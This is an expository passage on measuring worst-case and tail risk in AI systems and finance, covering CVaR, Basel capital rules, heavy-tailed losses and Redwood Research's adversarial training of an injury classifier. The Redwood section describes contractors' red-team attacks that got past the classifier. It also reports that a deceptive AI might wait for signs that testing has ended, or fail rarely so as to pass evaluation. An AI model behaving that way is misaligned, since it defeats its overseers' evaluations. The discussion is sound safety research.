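The threshold should depend on how the system will be used. A person who sends C its worst query 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting the worst text at least once, so a threshold of 1% is much too high if people can retry freely. Whoever chooses $X$ also has to decide whether it covers only the queries ordinary users send or everything a determined adversary might type.

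In either version, an evaluator who searches for bad queries finds only a lower limit on the worst case, while formal verification gives an upper limit. The evaluator defines a region of inputs, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. One method calculates, layer by layer through to the output, the highest and lowest values that the network could produce for any input in that region. If the whole output range meets the specification, the network meets it for every input in the region, including untested ones.

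The proof applies only inside the region, and the calculated ranges may be so wide that a safe network fails the check. Two larger obstacles, according to Christiano, are that it is very hard to verify anything about a network complex enough to be interesting, and that for many harms nobody can write down what to verify. A rule such as "no answer helps someone commit a crime" lacks the mathematical definition that "no pixel change of this size alters the label" has.

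### Measuring catastrophe from a baseline

Even with a stated set of contingencies, researchers need a scale for how severe an outcome is. Theorists often compare a system's performance with the best achievable result, and sometimes with the worst. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that neither comparison identifies a catastrophe.

A system that falls short of the best possible result may still do a great deal of good. A capable and malicious system would bring about the worst achievable result, but most alignment researchers worry about systems that cause a catastrophe as a by-product of pursuing some other goal. The paper's analogy is with people who cut down a rainforest. They cause a catastrophe for the animals without intending to harm them, though deliberate torture would be even worse. If researchers counted only outcomes as bad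 as torture as catastrophes, they would miss the destruction of the forest.

Marklund and colleagues propose two other reference points. The baseline value $V_{\text{base}}$ is how well things would go if nobody deployed the system. A result below it means that the system has done harm, though perhaps only by knocking over a vase. The orthogonal value $V_{\text{orth}}$ is how well things would go if the world followed a course unrelated to what people want. Formally, this is the course with the shortest possible computer description among those that are statistically independent of human preferences. A system's performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$, between 0 and 1, if

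$$V \le V_{\text{base}} - \eta\,(V_{\text{base}} - V_{\text{orth}})$$

At $\eta = 1$, the system has undone everything that made the world better for people than an arbitrary one.

In the paper's simplest example, the state of the world is a position on a 48-by-48 grid, with one especially good location and one especially bad one. People have already moved the world towards the good location and will continue to do so. The baseline value is about 7.8, with 4.1 from the starting position and 3.7 from the improvement people would make on their own. The orthogonal value is 0. A system with an expected value of 3.9 or less would therefore be catastrophic to degree 0.5.

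The paper also discusses Minecraft, a computer game in which players build cities out of blocks. If every block were random, the city would be gone, which most players would call a catastrophe. But random blocks would still be far better than the worst possible city for the person in the example, who has a phobia of spiders and would hate a city of giant spider-shaped buildings.

Marklund and colleagues define performance as an expected value, so despite its name, this definition doesn't measure a worst case and can miss a small chance of disaster. In the grid example, a system with a 99% chance of raising the value to 9 and a 1% chance of reducing it to 0 has an expected value of 8.91. That is above the baseline, so under this definition the system isn't catastrophic to any degree. An evaluator could find such a risk by applying the same scale to each outcome separately and then looking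 at the worst ones.

The definition also covers the harm from flawed specifications, which loss leaves out, because it compares results with what people actually want.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make a language system avoid one type of failure almost completely. They gave the system three sentences of a story and asked it for one more, which could not introduce a physical injury to any character. They used injuries to stand in for catastrophes because people can recognise injuries without special training.

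A generator trained on fan fiction proposed sentences, and a classifier with 304 million parameters, small even then, scored each one for the likelihood that it introduced an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system rejected the sentence and tried another. The team wanted the strictest threshold that would not noticeably reduce the quality of the stories, and chose about 0.2%. At that level the classifier rejected more than half of the proposed sentences. Even so, human raters preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones in about 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality.

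The team then used adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that a system gets wrong and training it on them. Contractors first wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe, which added 1,492 training examples. GPT-3, a language model, then paraphrased these passages to produce 12,514 more. Finally, contractors added 4,904 examples by rewriting injurious passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The team removed the same number of ordinary examples, so that any improvement would come from the kind of data and not the amount.

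To measure the effect, contractors attacked the original classifier and the final one. The team also tested both on 100,033 ordinary passages, of which 2,447 described injuries.

| Measurement | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to find a failure, with the tool (95% interval) | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
| Minutes to find a failure, without the tool (95% interval) | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
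| Injuries missed in ordinary passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Failures became about twice as hard to find, but the ordinary failure rate didn't measurably change. One intermediate classifier missed two injuries and another missed three. The strict threshold had already made ordinary failures rare before any adversarial training. With only two misses, the test could not have detected even a halving of the rate.

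Worst-case loss can also improve with almost no change in average loss, because the passages used in attacks may be rare. If the strange passages that contractors write make up one in a million passages in ordinary use, fixing every failure on them lowers the ordinary failure rate by at most one in a million. A developer who looked only at the average would see no benefit from the work, and looking only at the attacks might lead them to wrongly expect ordinary use to become safer.

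In a later interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler connected the two measurements to two ways a deceptive system might misbehave after release. He said that such a system could wait for a clear sign that testing was over, the kind of change that adversarial attacks try to imitate. It could also fail at random, so rarely that it would probably pass testing but fail at some point during a much longer period of use. Measuring the ordinary failure rate addresses that second risk.

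The experiment provides weaker evidence about the true worst case. The time contractors need to find a failure measures how hard failures are to find, not how bad they can be. The contractors' successful attacks did become milder. In a sample of ten against the original classifier, the most serious implied that a character had lost his only hand, while the most serious of ten against the final classifier implied only that a character's father had died in the past. But one researcher judged the severity of these passages, and Ziegler and colleagues reported that members of their team could produce more serious failures than the contractors did.

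After publication, a team member spent about 40 minutes writing a passage with an obvious and severe injury, and the classifier scored it 0.10%, low enough to pass. Follow-up tests also showed that the final classifier had barely learned from the attacks. With a cut-off of 50% instead of the strict threshold, the classifier labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although most of them contained injuries. The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of these particular attacks.

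Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for a far lower failure rate and later said its original announcement had been too positive, but it didn't conclude that adversarial training can't work. It had updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the final tool, so contractors could reuse the same tricks. It had also asked them for the lowest possible scores, which encouraged borderline injuries instead of serious ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about larger models or better-designed training, but it shows that severe failures can still be easy to find after attack time doubles.

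### When a negligible possibility decides everything

The best-known objection to worst-case reasoning comes from a dispute about justice. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people choosing a society's rules without knowing their own place in it would follow maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. This is minimax expressed in gains instead of losses. The economist John Harsanyi replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that the principle leads to absurd decisions.

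His example is a New Yorker who can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. Dying in a crash is worse than having a dull, badly paid job, so maximin favours New York, however safe the flight and however good the job in Chicago.

People also die in New York traffic, so if the set includes every possible accident, the worst outcome of both jobs is death, and maximin gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The same problem arises with the language model that could write any text. Depending on which outcomes the set includes, a very unlikely one either decides the choice or makes all the options equal.

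Rawls defended maximin only for unusual choices, in which the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and faces other options with outcomes that nobody could accept. The flight to Chicago isn't such a choice, because airline accident statistics are reliable and the better job matters a great deal. Releasing a powerful new kind of AI system fits better, since its failure probabilities may be unknown and some of its failures may be irreversible. But the condition about gains is harder to meet. If the system could help cure diseases, people care about those gains, and the worst case without it includes deaths that it would have prevented.

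Another reply is to leave out contingencies below some minimum probability. This removes the plane crash, but it requires at least rough probability estimates, which minimax was supposed to do without. The limit also has to apply to the total probability of a catastrophe. Otherwise, someone could divide a one-in-a-million disaster into a thousand narrower scenarios, each one in a billion, and exclude them all. A limit on the total probability is much like the aviation target, and it answers Harsanyi by accepting that probabilities matter.

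A developer can also treat the worst case as a constraint and use the average to choose among the systems that satisfy it. Ziegler and colleagues describe their goal as avoiding catastrophic failures while keeping good average performance. In practice, they set their threshold as cautiously as they could without making the stories worse. They could be very cautious because there are many good ways to continue a story without hurting anyone. Harsanyi's objection applies more strongly to a medical assistant, which might be able to rule out every harmful answer only by refusing questions that patients urgently need answered.

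## The case for averaging only the worst outcomes

A medical assistant chosen for its worst case may refuse too many questions, and one chosen for its average may badly harm a few patients. The tail average is a compromise. It leaves out the ordinary cases, so thousands of good answers can't offset the bad ones. It also weights the bad cases by their probability, so a very unlikely disaster adds little to the average unless its loss is enormous.

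### From the average to the maximum

Suppose a software module loses 100 units on 4% of its tasks and nothing on the rest. The level of the tail average determines how many harmless tasks it includes.

| Level | Tasks averaged | Tail average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 4 |
| 50% | worst 50% | 8 |
| 90% | worst 10% | 40 |
| 95% | worst 5% | 80 |
| 96% or more | worst 4% or fewer | 100 |

At level 0 the tail average equals the ordinary average, and as the level approaches 1 it approaches the largest loss that has nonzero probability.

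Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way to calculate the tail average without first finding the quantile:

$$T_\alpha = \min_t \left\{\, t + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,E\big[(L-t)_+\big] \right\}$$

We can think of $t$ as a reserve that the operator sets aside for each task. The term $(L-t)_+$ is the part of the loss that the reserve doesn't cover, and it is zero when the reserve is large enough. $E$ averages this uncovered loss over all contingencies. Dividing by $1-\alpha$ gives uncovered losses more weight, so at level 95% each uncovered unit counts as 20 units.

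Raising the reserve by one unit costs one unit and saves 20 units times the probability that the loss exceeds the reserve, so it is worth doing as long as that probability is above 5%. The reserve with the lowest total cost is therefore the 95% quantile, and that cost is the tail average. For the module, a reserve of 0 costs 20 × 4 = 80, a reserve of 50 costs 50 + 20 × 2 = 90, and a reserve of 100 costs 100. The minimum is 80, as in the table.

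The formula is useful mainly because it makes the tail average easy to minimise. With test results in place of the true distribution, $E$ becomes a plain average over the results, and the quantity to minimise is a convex function of $t$ made of straight segments. A designer can also adjust the system and $t$ at the same time. For an investment portfolio, this makes the whole problem a linear program, which computers could solve quickly even in 1999. A quantile calculated from scenarios can have many local minima, which makes the best portfolio hard to find. For neural networks, the formula no longer guarantees a single minimum, but developers can still train on it. Only examples with losses above $t$ then affect the training, which at level 99% is about one example in a hundred.

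Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that minimising the variance, the quantile or the tail average gives the same portfolio at any level of 50% or more, provided that losses are normally distributed and the required return is a binding constraint. But the losses of a system that nearly always has zero loss and occasionally a large one are far from normally distributed. Their first paper also assumed that losses vary continuously. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the method to discrete losses, such as those from test results.

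### An opponent with limited power

The tail average has a second interpretation, which may matter more for AI systems. Imagine an opponent who can change how often each contingency occurs, but can multiply its probability by at most $1/(1-\alpha)$. The tail average is the highest average loss that this opponent can cause:

$$T_\alpha = \max_Q \sum_s Q(s)\,\ell(s) \quad\text{where}\quad Q(s) \le \frac{p(s)}{1-\alpha} \text{ for every } s$$

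Here $Q$ is the opponent's set of probabilities, which must still add up to 1. Herdegen and Munari (2023), in *An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall*, prove the result using little more than basic facts about quantiles. At the 95% level, the opponent can multiply any probability by up to 20. For the module, the opponent raises the failure rate from 4% to 80%, which makes the average loss 80.

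At level 0 the multiplier is 1, so the opponent can't change the probabilities and the result is the ordinary average. Near level 1 the opponent can make almost any contingency certain. This is Wald's game against Nature with a limit on how far Nature can depart from the estimated probabilities.

Choosing the system that performs best against such an opponent is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the highest average loss over a set of plausible distributions. Someone who trusts the estimated probabilities less would choose a larger set. For example, a developer may have tested a model on last year's questions and expect next year's to differ. If no question becomes more than 20 times as common, and the loss on each stays the same, next year's average loss can't exceed the 95% tail average on last year's distribution.

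The guarantee doesn't cover new contingencies that had zero probability in last year's distribution, because their probability is still zero after the opponent multiplies it by 20. The developer also needs the tail average over the true distribution of last year's questions, which a test sample can only estimate.

### Adding two modules together

Much of the support for the tail average comes from a list of conditions that any sensible measure of risk ought to satisfy. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four and called the measures that satisfy them coherent. In terms of losses, they are:

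- If one system loses at least as much as another in every contingency, its risk is at least as high (monotonicity).
- Adding a fixed loss to every contingency adds the same amount to the risk (translation invariance).
- Multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number (positive homogeneity).
- The risk of two systems together is at most the sum of their separate risks (subadditivity).

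A quantile satisfies the first three but not always the fourth. Suppose a product contains two copies of the module that fail independently. Both fail on 0.16% of tasks, exactly one fails on 7.68%, and neither fails on 92.16%. Since at least one fails on more than 5% of tasks, the pair's 95% quantile is 100, although each module's is 0. The pair's worst 5% consists of the 0.16% of tasks with a loss of 200 and another 4.84% with a loss of 100, so its tail average is 103.2.

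| Measure | One module | Sum for two | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 95% quantile | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 95% tail average | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |
| Worst-case loss | 100 | 200 | 200 |

This could easily mislead a company that asks every team to keep its 95% quantile at zero. Twenty teams could each pass with such a module, and the finished product would fail somewhere on 56% of tasks. If the product's loss is the sum of the modules' losses, its tail average is never more than the sum of their tail averages, so the company can't underestimate it by adding them up.

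The imaginary opponent can raise a module's failure rate to 80% when it attacks that module alone. To attack both modules, it has to choose one set of probabilities for the pair. After raising the first module's failure rate to 80%, it can raise the second's only to 23.2%, for a total of 103.2. Two opponents who each attack one module can always do at least as much damage as one who attacks both, and Herdegen and Munari derive subadditivity from this.

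The shortcut of averaging all losses at or above the quantile can be incoherent when particular loss values have positive probability, as Acerbi and Tasche warned. It gives 4 for each module alone and about 102 for the pair, far above the sum of 8.

Acerbi and Tasche consider these conditions part of what risk means, and compare using a measure that violates them to using a thermometer whose reading doesn't rise with the heat. Their position seems too strong. Rau-Bredow, in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer* (2019), disputes subadditivity as a general requirement. *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* shows that a subadditive rule for setting reserves can leave more losses uncovered after a merger.

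This can happen if each module fails on 6% of tasks instead of 4%. Each then has a 95% tail average of 100, and a reserve of 100 covers the most it can lose. The pair's tail average is 107.2, so a joint reserve of that size falls 92.8 units short when both modules fail, which happens on 0.36% of tasks. Separate reserves would always cover the losses, though a defender can point out that they require nearly twice as much money.

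Coherence can't settle the choice between the three main measures, because the average and the maximum are coherent too. The argument excludes only the quantile.

### Why bank regulators changed their measure

Banks have to hold capital against losses on the assets they trade. J.P. Morgan's RiskMetrics package made the quantile of losses a popular measure of risk in the 1990s, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision soon adopted it for its capital rule. According to the textbook chapter *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book*, the rule used the 99% quantile over ten days.

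Measuring risk by a quantile gives traders an incentive to risk rare, large losses. Suppose a trader sells protection against an event with a probability of 0.9%. The trader collects the premium, and the 99% quantile shows no loss, however much the bank would have to pay if the event happened. The 97.5% tail average includes the event and is about 36% of the payout, before subtracting the premium.

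The Financial Stability Institute's summary *Revised market risk framework* (2017) attributes the reform to weaknesses in the old rules that left trading books badly short of capital before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. In May 2012 the committee proposed replacing the quantile with the tail average because, according to a summary by the law firm CMS (2012), the tail average "better captures" the risk of extreme losses. Rau-Bredow also connects the change with the fact that the quantile is not subadditive. The committee published the new standard in January 2016.

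The committee lowered the level from 99% to 97.5% when it changed the measure. For normally distributed losses, the 99% quantile is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and the 97.5% tail average is 2.34. A bank with such losses would therefore need almost the same capital as before, while a bank with more extreme losses would need more. The proposal also called for banks to calculate the figure for a period of severe financial stress, so the result depends partly on which past crisis they use.

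Herdegen and Munari note that Switzerland uses the tail average for insurers, while the European Union uses the quantile.

### Checking a tail forecast

A regulator can check a quantile forecast by counting the days when losses exceed it. If a 99% quantile is correct, that should happen on about two or three of 250 trading days. A tail average is harder to check because the size of the losses matters too, and only about six trading days a year fall in the worst 2.5%.

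People also disputed whether such forecasts could be checked properly. To compare two forecasters, a regulator needs a score, meaning a penalty calculated from each forecast and what then happened. Squared error suits forecasts of an average, because the true average has the lowest expected squared error. Another score does the same for quantiles. Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed that no score does this for the tail average.

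An example with a level of 50% shows why. Half of a system's requests are routine, and the system loses 2 units on each. The other half are unusual, and the system loses 4 units on a quarter of them and nothing on the rest. The tail average is 2 for routine requests and also 2 for unusual ones, because the worst half of the unusual outcomes consists of equal numbers of 4s and 0s.

A score that worked would therefore give the forecast "2" the lowest expected penalty on each kind of request, and so on the mixture. But the worst half of all requests consists of the one-eighth that lose 4 and another three-eighths that lose 2, so the tail average for the mixture is 2.5 and the score would give the lowest expected penalty to the wrong forecast.

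Some people in finance concluded that nobody could test tail averages against outcomes. Acerbi and Szekely (2014) replied in *Back-testing expected shortfall* that a score is needed for ranking forecasts, not for testing whether one forecast is wrong, and they proposed tests of the second kind. Fissler and Ziegel (2016), in *Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle*, then showed that suitable scores do exist if each forecaster states the quantile and the tail average together. If $q$ is the forecast quantile, $e$ the forecast tail average (which must be positive) and $L$ the actual loss, one such score is

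$$S = \log e + \frac{1}{e}\left(q + \frac{(L-q)_+}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with $q$ as the reserve. Its expected value is lowest when $q$ is the true quantile, where it equals the true tail average $T$. The expected score is then $\log e + T/e$, which is lowest when $e = T$. A forecaster therefore minimizes the expected penalty by reporting both numbers truthfully.

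This removes the objection in principle, but a score based on six bad days a year is still very noisy. The Basel rules base capital requirements on the tail average and still test banks' models by counting how often losses exceed a quantile.

### Choosing prompts and policies

Developers of language models have begun to use these methods. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) apply them in *Prompt Risk Control* to the choice of a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The prompt with the best average result may still produce very bad answers for a few users. Their method has four steps:

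1. Write a set of candidate prompts, and choose a loss, a measure such as the tail average, and the highest acceptable value.
2. Run the model with each prompt on a sample of inputs and score the answers.
3. Calculate an upper limit for the measure that allows for bad luck in the sample.
4. Keep only the prompts whose upper limit is acceptable.

The developer chooses the probability, such as 95%, that all surviving prompts meet the requirement on the full distribution of inputs, and can then pick the most helpful of those prompts. Zollo and colleagues tested the method on open-ended chat, summaries of medical questions and code generation, and extended it to inputs that change after release.

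How low the upper limit can be depends on the sample size and the maximum possible loss. Suppose the maximum loss is 1, and the sample is too small to rule out that 0.5% of answers reach it. The limit on the 95% tail average must then be at least 0.005 / 0.05 = 0.1, even if every answer in the sample was harmless. If the loss has no maximum, a sample alone can't provide any limit.

Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, proposes a similar procedure for systems that act. Each policy, or rule for choosing actions, must meet limits on its tail average and on its probability of violating a constraint. An evaluator then compares the expected utilities of only the policies that meet both limits. Duffey illustrates this with a constructed simulation, not a test of a real AI system.

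In the simulation, conditions start out normal and have a 2% chance of turning bad permanently at each of 20 steps. An aggressive policy earns 1.2 units per normal step and a cautious one earns 1.0. Both lose 2 units per bad step, and the aggressive policy also loses 10 units once, when conditions turn bad. A run violates the constraint if its total is −40 or lower.

| Result over 200,000 runs | Aggressive policy | Cautious policy |
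|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 8.753 | 8.874 |
| Probability of violating the constraint | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Tail average, worst 5% | 47.4 | 37.6 |

The expected utilities differ by little more than 1%, while the aggressive policy's tail average is 26% higher. Duffey concludes that expected performance is not enough to judge alignment. But the cautious policy is better on every measure, so an evaluator who looked only at expected utility would also have chosen it. The example shows that the average can make a large difference in tail risk look small, but it doesn't show that relying on the average leads to the wrong choice.

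If the aggressive policy earned 1.3 units per normal step instead of 1.2, its expected utility would be about 10.4 and its tail average would still be about 47.3. The aggressive policy would then score better on the average, but the cautious one would score better on the tail average. Which measure is right depends on whether the extra earnings are worth the worse bad runs, and the simulation can't determine that.

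### The choice of level

The main practical objection to the tail average is that someone has to choose the level, and that choice can reverse a ranking, as it did for systems A and B. A company that chooses the level after seeing the results can often choose which system ranks first.

Fixing the level before the test prevents this kind of cheating, but someone still has to choose the level. Thinking about the imaginary opponent can help. A developer who thinks dangerous requests might become ten times as common after release has a reason to use 90%, and one who fears a hundredfold increase has a reason to use 99%. These estimates are still guesses, but people can argue about them using evidence from earlier releases.

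An evaluator can also report the tail average at every level. If one system's tail average is lower at every level, its average loss is also lower under any rescaling that never favours a larger loss and counts each extra unit of damage at least as much as the one before. Two people who disagree about how severely to weight disasters will then agree on which system is better. If each system has the lower tail average at some levels, the choice depends on values or on guesses about future use, which reporting a single level would not show.

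### Preferences that change with the question

Defenders of the average object more deeply that preferences based on a tail average can violate the independence condition, which requires that swapping equally bad parts of a gamble not change how bad the whole is. In the system with routine and unusual requests, both kinds have a tail average of 2, so they count as equally bad. Yet replacing the unusual requests with routine ones lowers the tail average of the whole from 2.5 to 2.

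In the same example, preferences based on the tail average are inconsistent over time. Suppose a rival system loses 2.2 units on every request. Before a request arrives, the first system has a tail average of 2.5 and the rival 2.2, so a developer who follows the tail average prefers the rival. Once the developer learns what kind of request has arrived, the first system's figure is 2, whichever kind it is, and the rival's is still 2.2. The developer would therefore want to switch to the first system on every request.

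One reply is to choose a plan in advance and keep to it. Another is to find the tail average for each kind of request and then take the tail average of those results. This gives 2 for the first system and 2.2 for the rival, which agrees with the later preference. *Dynamic coherent risk measures* shows more generally how coherent measures can remain consistent as information arrives. But taking tail averages in stages can make a measure much more cautious than its stated level suggests. Two independent stages at a level of 50% can amount to averaging only the worst quarter of outcomes, and after many stages the result may be close to the maximum loss.

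One can also reject the independence condition, at least where people don't trust the probabilities. Foellmer and Weber's *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures* connects a broad family of risk measures with theories of choice that relax the classical axioms. Someone who sees the tail average as protection against an opponent has a reason to relax them, because the opponent chooses the worst probabilities for the whole mixture, and these may not be the worst for each part.

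This reply doesn't help a developer who trusts the probabilities and simply dislikes disasters. That developer could assign larger losses to disasters and use the average, which avoids both inconsistencies. Using the tail average only as a limit, as Duffey does, doesn't avoid them, because a system can meet the limit on each kind of request and exceed it on a mixture of them. Many organisations may still prefer the limit, since people can agree on one without agreeing on the exact loss for every kind of harm.

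### Where the tail probabilities come from

A tail average requires a credible estimate of how losses are distributed where data is scarcest. Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, says that this scarcity makes errors in modelling the tail unavoidable. Worst-case loss doesn't require such an estimate, and the ordinary average is often less sensitive to errors in it.

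A cautious evaluator could calculate the tail average for many distributions close to the estimated one and report the highest. Deo shows that this can greatly exaggerate the risk. A popular method includes every distribution reachable by moving the estimated probabilities a short average distance. Moving a tiny probability very far adds little to that average, so the set includes distributions with far more extreme losses than the estimated one. As the events considered become rarer, the reported figure can grow like a power of the estimated distribution's tail average. If that power were 2, a tail average of 1,000 would become something like a million.

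Deo's remedy is to estimate how quickly losses grow in a part of the tail that still contains enough data, extend that pattern to rarer events, and exclude distributions with more extreme tails. With 10,000 results, for example, an evaluator could use the worst 100 to estimate losses that occur once in 10,000 cases or less often. In experiments with simulated losses, Danish fire losses and stock-market data, the method's estimates were much less inflated than those of the standard methods and did not understate the risk.

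The method relies on the most severe losses following the same pattern as the moderately severe ones. That may be reasonable for fires, which come in all sizes. It is harder to defend for an AI system whose ordinary failures are wrong answers and whose worst failure would be an attack on another company's computers, because the wrong answers may provide no evidence of how likely the attack is. The method also can't be used if all 10,000 test results have a loss of zero, because there is no pattern to extend.

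## How much of the total loss rare events carry

Estimating the far tail matters only if it contains a large share of the total loss. An evaluator can estimate the average from ordinary failures with little error if very large losses are rare enough. If they are more common, a few events account for most of the total, and an average that leaves them out is far too low.

### Thin tails and power laws

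In a thin tail, losses become unlikely very quickly as they get larger. Suppose the losses from failures follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. About one in 150 of the losses above 5 exceeds 10, but only about two in $10^{22}$ of the losses above 50 exceed 100.

In a power law, doubling the loss always divides the probability by the same number. If $x_0$ is the smallest loss and $k$ is the tail index, then

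$$P(L > x) = \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{k} \quad\text{for } x \ge x_0$$

At $k = 1$, half of the losses above 50 exceed 100, and half of the losses above 5 million exceed 10 million. A smaller $k$ means a heavier tail.

The loss exceeded in a fraction $f$ of failures is $x_0 f^{-1/k}$. When $k$ is above 1, the tail average beyond that quantile is $k/(k-1)$ times the quantile. Dividing the loss in the worst fraction $f$ by the total loss gives a simple formula for its share:

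$$\text{share of the worst } f = f^{\,1-1/k}$$

| Distribution | Tail average ÷ quantile | Share of the worst 1% | Share of the worst one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.2 (at 99%) | 5.6% | 0.0015% |
| Power law, k = 3 | 1.5 | 4.6% | 0.01% |
| Power law, k = 2 | 2 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Power law, k = 1.5 | 3 | 22% | 1% |
| Power law, k = 1.1 | 11 | 66% | 28% |

The worst 1% of events carry slightly more of the total loss under the exponential distribution than under the power law with $k = 3$, but the worst one in a million carry about seven times as much under the power law. An evaluator who looks only at the worst 1% could therefore mistake a power law for a thin-tailed distribution.

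These are shares of failures, not of tasks. If a system fails on one task in 1,000, its worst 1% of failures occur on one task in 100,000.

At $k = 3$, the average mostly reflects ordinary failures, so people who want to reduce rare disasters have reason to want another measure. At $k = 1.1$, two-thirds of the average comes from the worst 1% of failures, and a developer who reduces the average has to reduce those. The choice between the average and the tail average then matters less than whether anyone can estimate either. Small errors in $k$ have large effects, since the tail average is 11 times the quantile at $k = 1.1$, but 6 times at 1.2 and 21 times at 1.05.

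### Why most samples look too good

When $k$ is above 2, losses have a finite variance, and the error of a sample average shrinks with the square root of the number of failures, so halving the error takes four times as many failures.

When $k$ is between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and most of the error in the average comes from the largest loss in the sample. Among $n$ failures, the largest loss is typically around $x_0 n^{1/k}$, which adds about $x_0 n^{1/k-1}$ to the average. The error shrinks in proportion to $n^{1/k-1}$, so halving it takes $2^{k/(k-1)}$ times as much data, which is 8 times as much at $k = 1.5$ and about 2,000 times as much at $k = 1.1$.

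The sample average is also more likely to be too low than too high. If $k$ is 1.1 and the smallest loss is 1, the true average is 11, and more than half of it comes from the largest 0.1% of losses. An evaluator who records 1,000 failures will see about one loss of that size, and it will probably not be among the even larger ones that make up most of that group's total. The typical sample average is therefore only about 6.

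In large samples, the chance that the sample average falls below the true average is $1/k$, or 67% at $k = 1.5$ and 91% at $k = 1.1$. The other samples contain a very large loss and overshoot by enough to make the sample average correct on average over many repetitions. But an evaluator usually has only one sample, and it will probably make the system look better than it is.

At $k = 1$ or below, the true average is infinite. Any sample has a finite average, but it keeps growing as more failures are recorded. At $k = 0.5$, ten times as many failures typically give an average ten times as high. The tail average is infinite at every level, and the worst case has no limit. Of the four measures, only the quantile stays finite, but it is also the one that fails the coherence conditions.

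The long-run argument for the average also fails when the tail exponent $k$ is below 1, because spreading losses over more tasks no longer makes them more predictable. For very high levels, the mean of two independent losses is $2^{1-k}$ times as likely to exceed the level as a single loss is. This ratio is a quarter at $k = 3$ but about 1.4 at $k = 0.5$, where pooling makes a very bad result more likely.

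### Two theorems about extremes

The central limit theorem describes the average of many observations. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) explains that extreme value theory, which rests on two theorems, similarly describes the largest observations.

Suppose an operator records the worst loss in each month, and each month contains many independent losses. If the distribution of these maxima, suitably rescaled, converges as the recording period gets longer, the limiting distribution can take only three forms: one with a power-law tail, one with a light tail and one with a fixed upper bound.

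The other concerns excesses over a high threshold. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, attribute it to Pickands and to Balkema and de Haan. It holds under the same conditions. For a heavy-tailed loss above a high enough threshold $u$, the excess follows approximately a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$P(L - u > y \mid L > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{y}{\mu}\right)^{-k}$$

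$\mu$ sets the scale. Two numbers, estimated from the losses above the threshold, describe the whole tail, including losses larger than any in the data, so an evaluator doesn't need to know how ordinary losses are distributed. Researchers have applied the same idea to queries sent to language models.

Neither theorem specifies how high the threshold has to be. A high threshold leaves few losses to fit, while a low one lets ordinary failures distort the estimate of $k$. Both theorems also assume that future losses come from the same distribution as past ones.

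Some authors use "tail index" for $1/k$ rather than $k$, so readers have to check which is meant. For example, *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) reports an index of 0.1862 for cyber losses and describes it as the exponent of a power law. The average loss is infinite if this index is $k$, but if it is $1/k$, then $k$ is about 5.4 and the tail is fairly mild.

### The dismal theorem

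A decision-maker may face a heavy tail even if the events have a thin one. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that not knowing the spread of a thin-tailed distribution is enough to cause this.

Let $C$ be future consumption as a multiple of today's. The economist Weitzman assumed that the value of one extra unit of future consumption is proportional to $C^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ measures aversion to risk and is plausibly about 2. If $\eta$ is 2 and a catastrophe cut consumption to 1% of today's level, an extra unit would be worth 10,000 times as much as now.

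Suppose the logarithm of $C$ follows a normal distribution. If people know its standard deviation, the expected value of an extra future unit is finite. But they have to estimate the standard deviation from a limited number of observations, and it could always be larger than their best estimate. Averaging over the possible values turns the normal distribution into Student's t distribution, which has a power-law tail. As the logarithm of $C$ falls, the value of an extra unit then grows exponentially while the probability shrinks only like a power, so the expected value is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but the expected value remains infinite for any finite number of them.

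Weitzman put a floor under consumption to avoid the literal conclusion that people should give up any amount today for one guaranteed unit in the future. The floor depends on how much people would pay to reduce the chance of civilisation ending, much as economists put a value on reducing the risk of one death. Under his "dismal theorem", the expected value of the guaranteed unit grows without limit as this price rises. Nobody knows the right price. If it is 100 times annual consumption per person, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and an extra unit there is worth about 10,000 times as much as one today. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1% and an extra unit there is worth about a million times as much.

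An analyst can remove infinite expected losses, which might seem a mathematical accident, by cutting off the tail of the distribution. Weitzman argued that this only replaces infinity with a large number that depends on where the analyst makes the cut. His arithmetic seems right to me, but it doesn't mean that his dismal theorem applies to every catastrophe.

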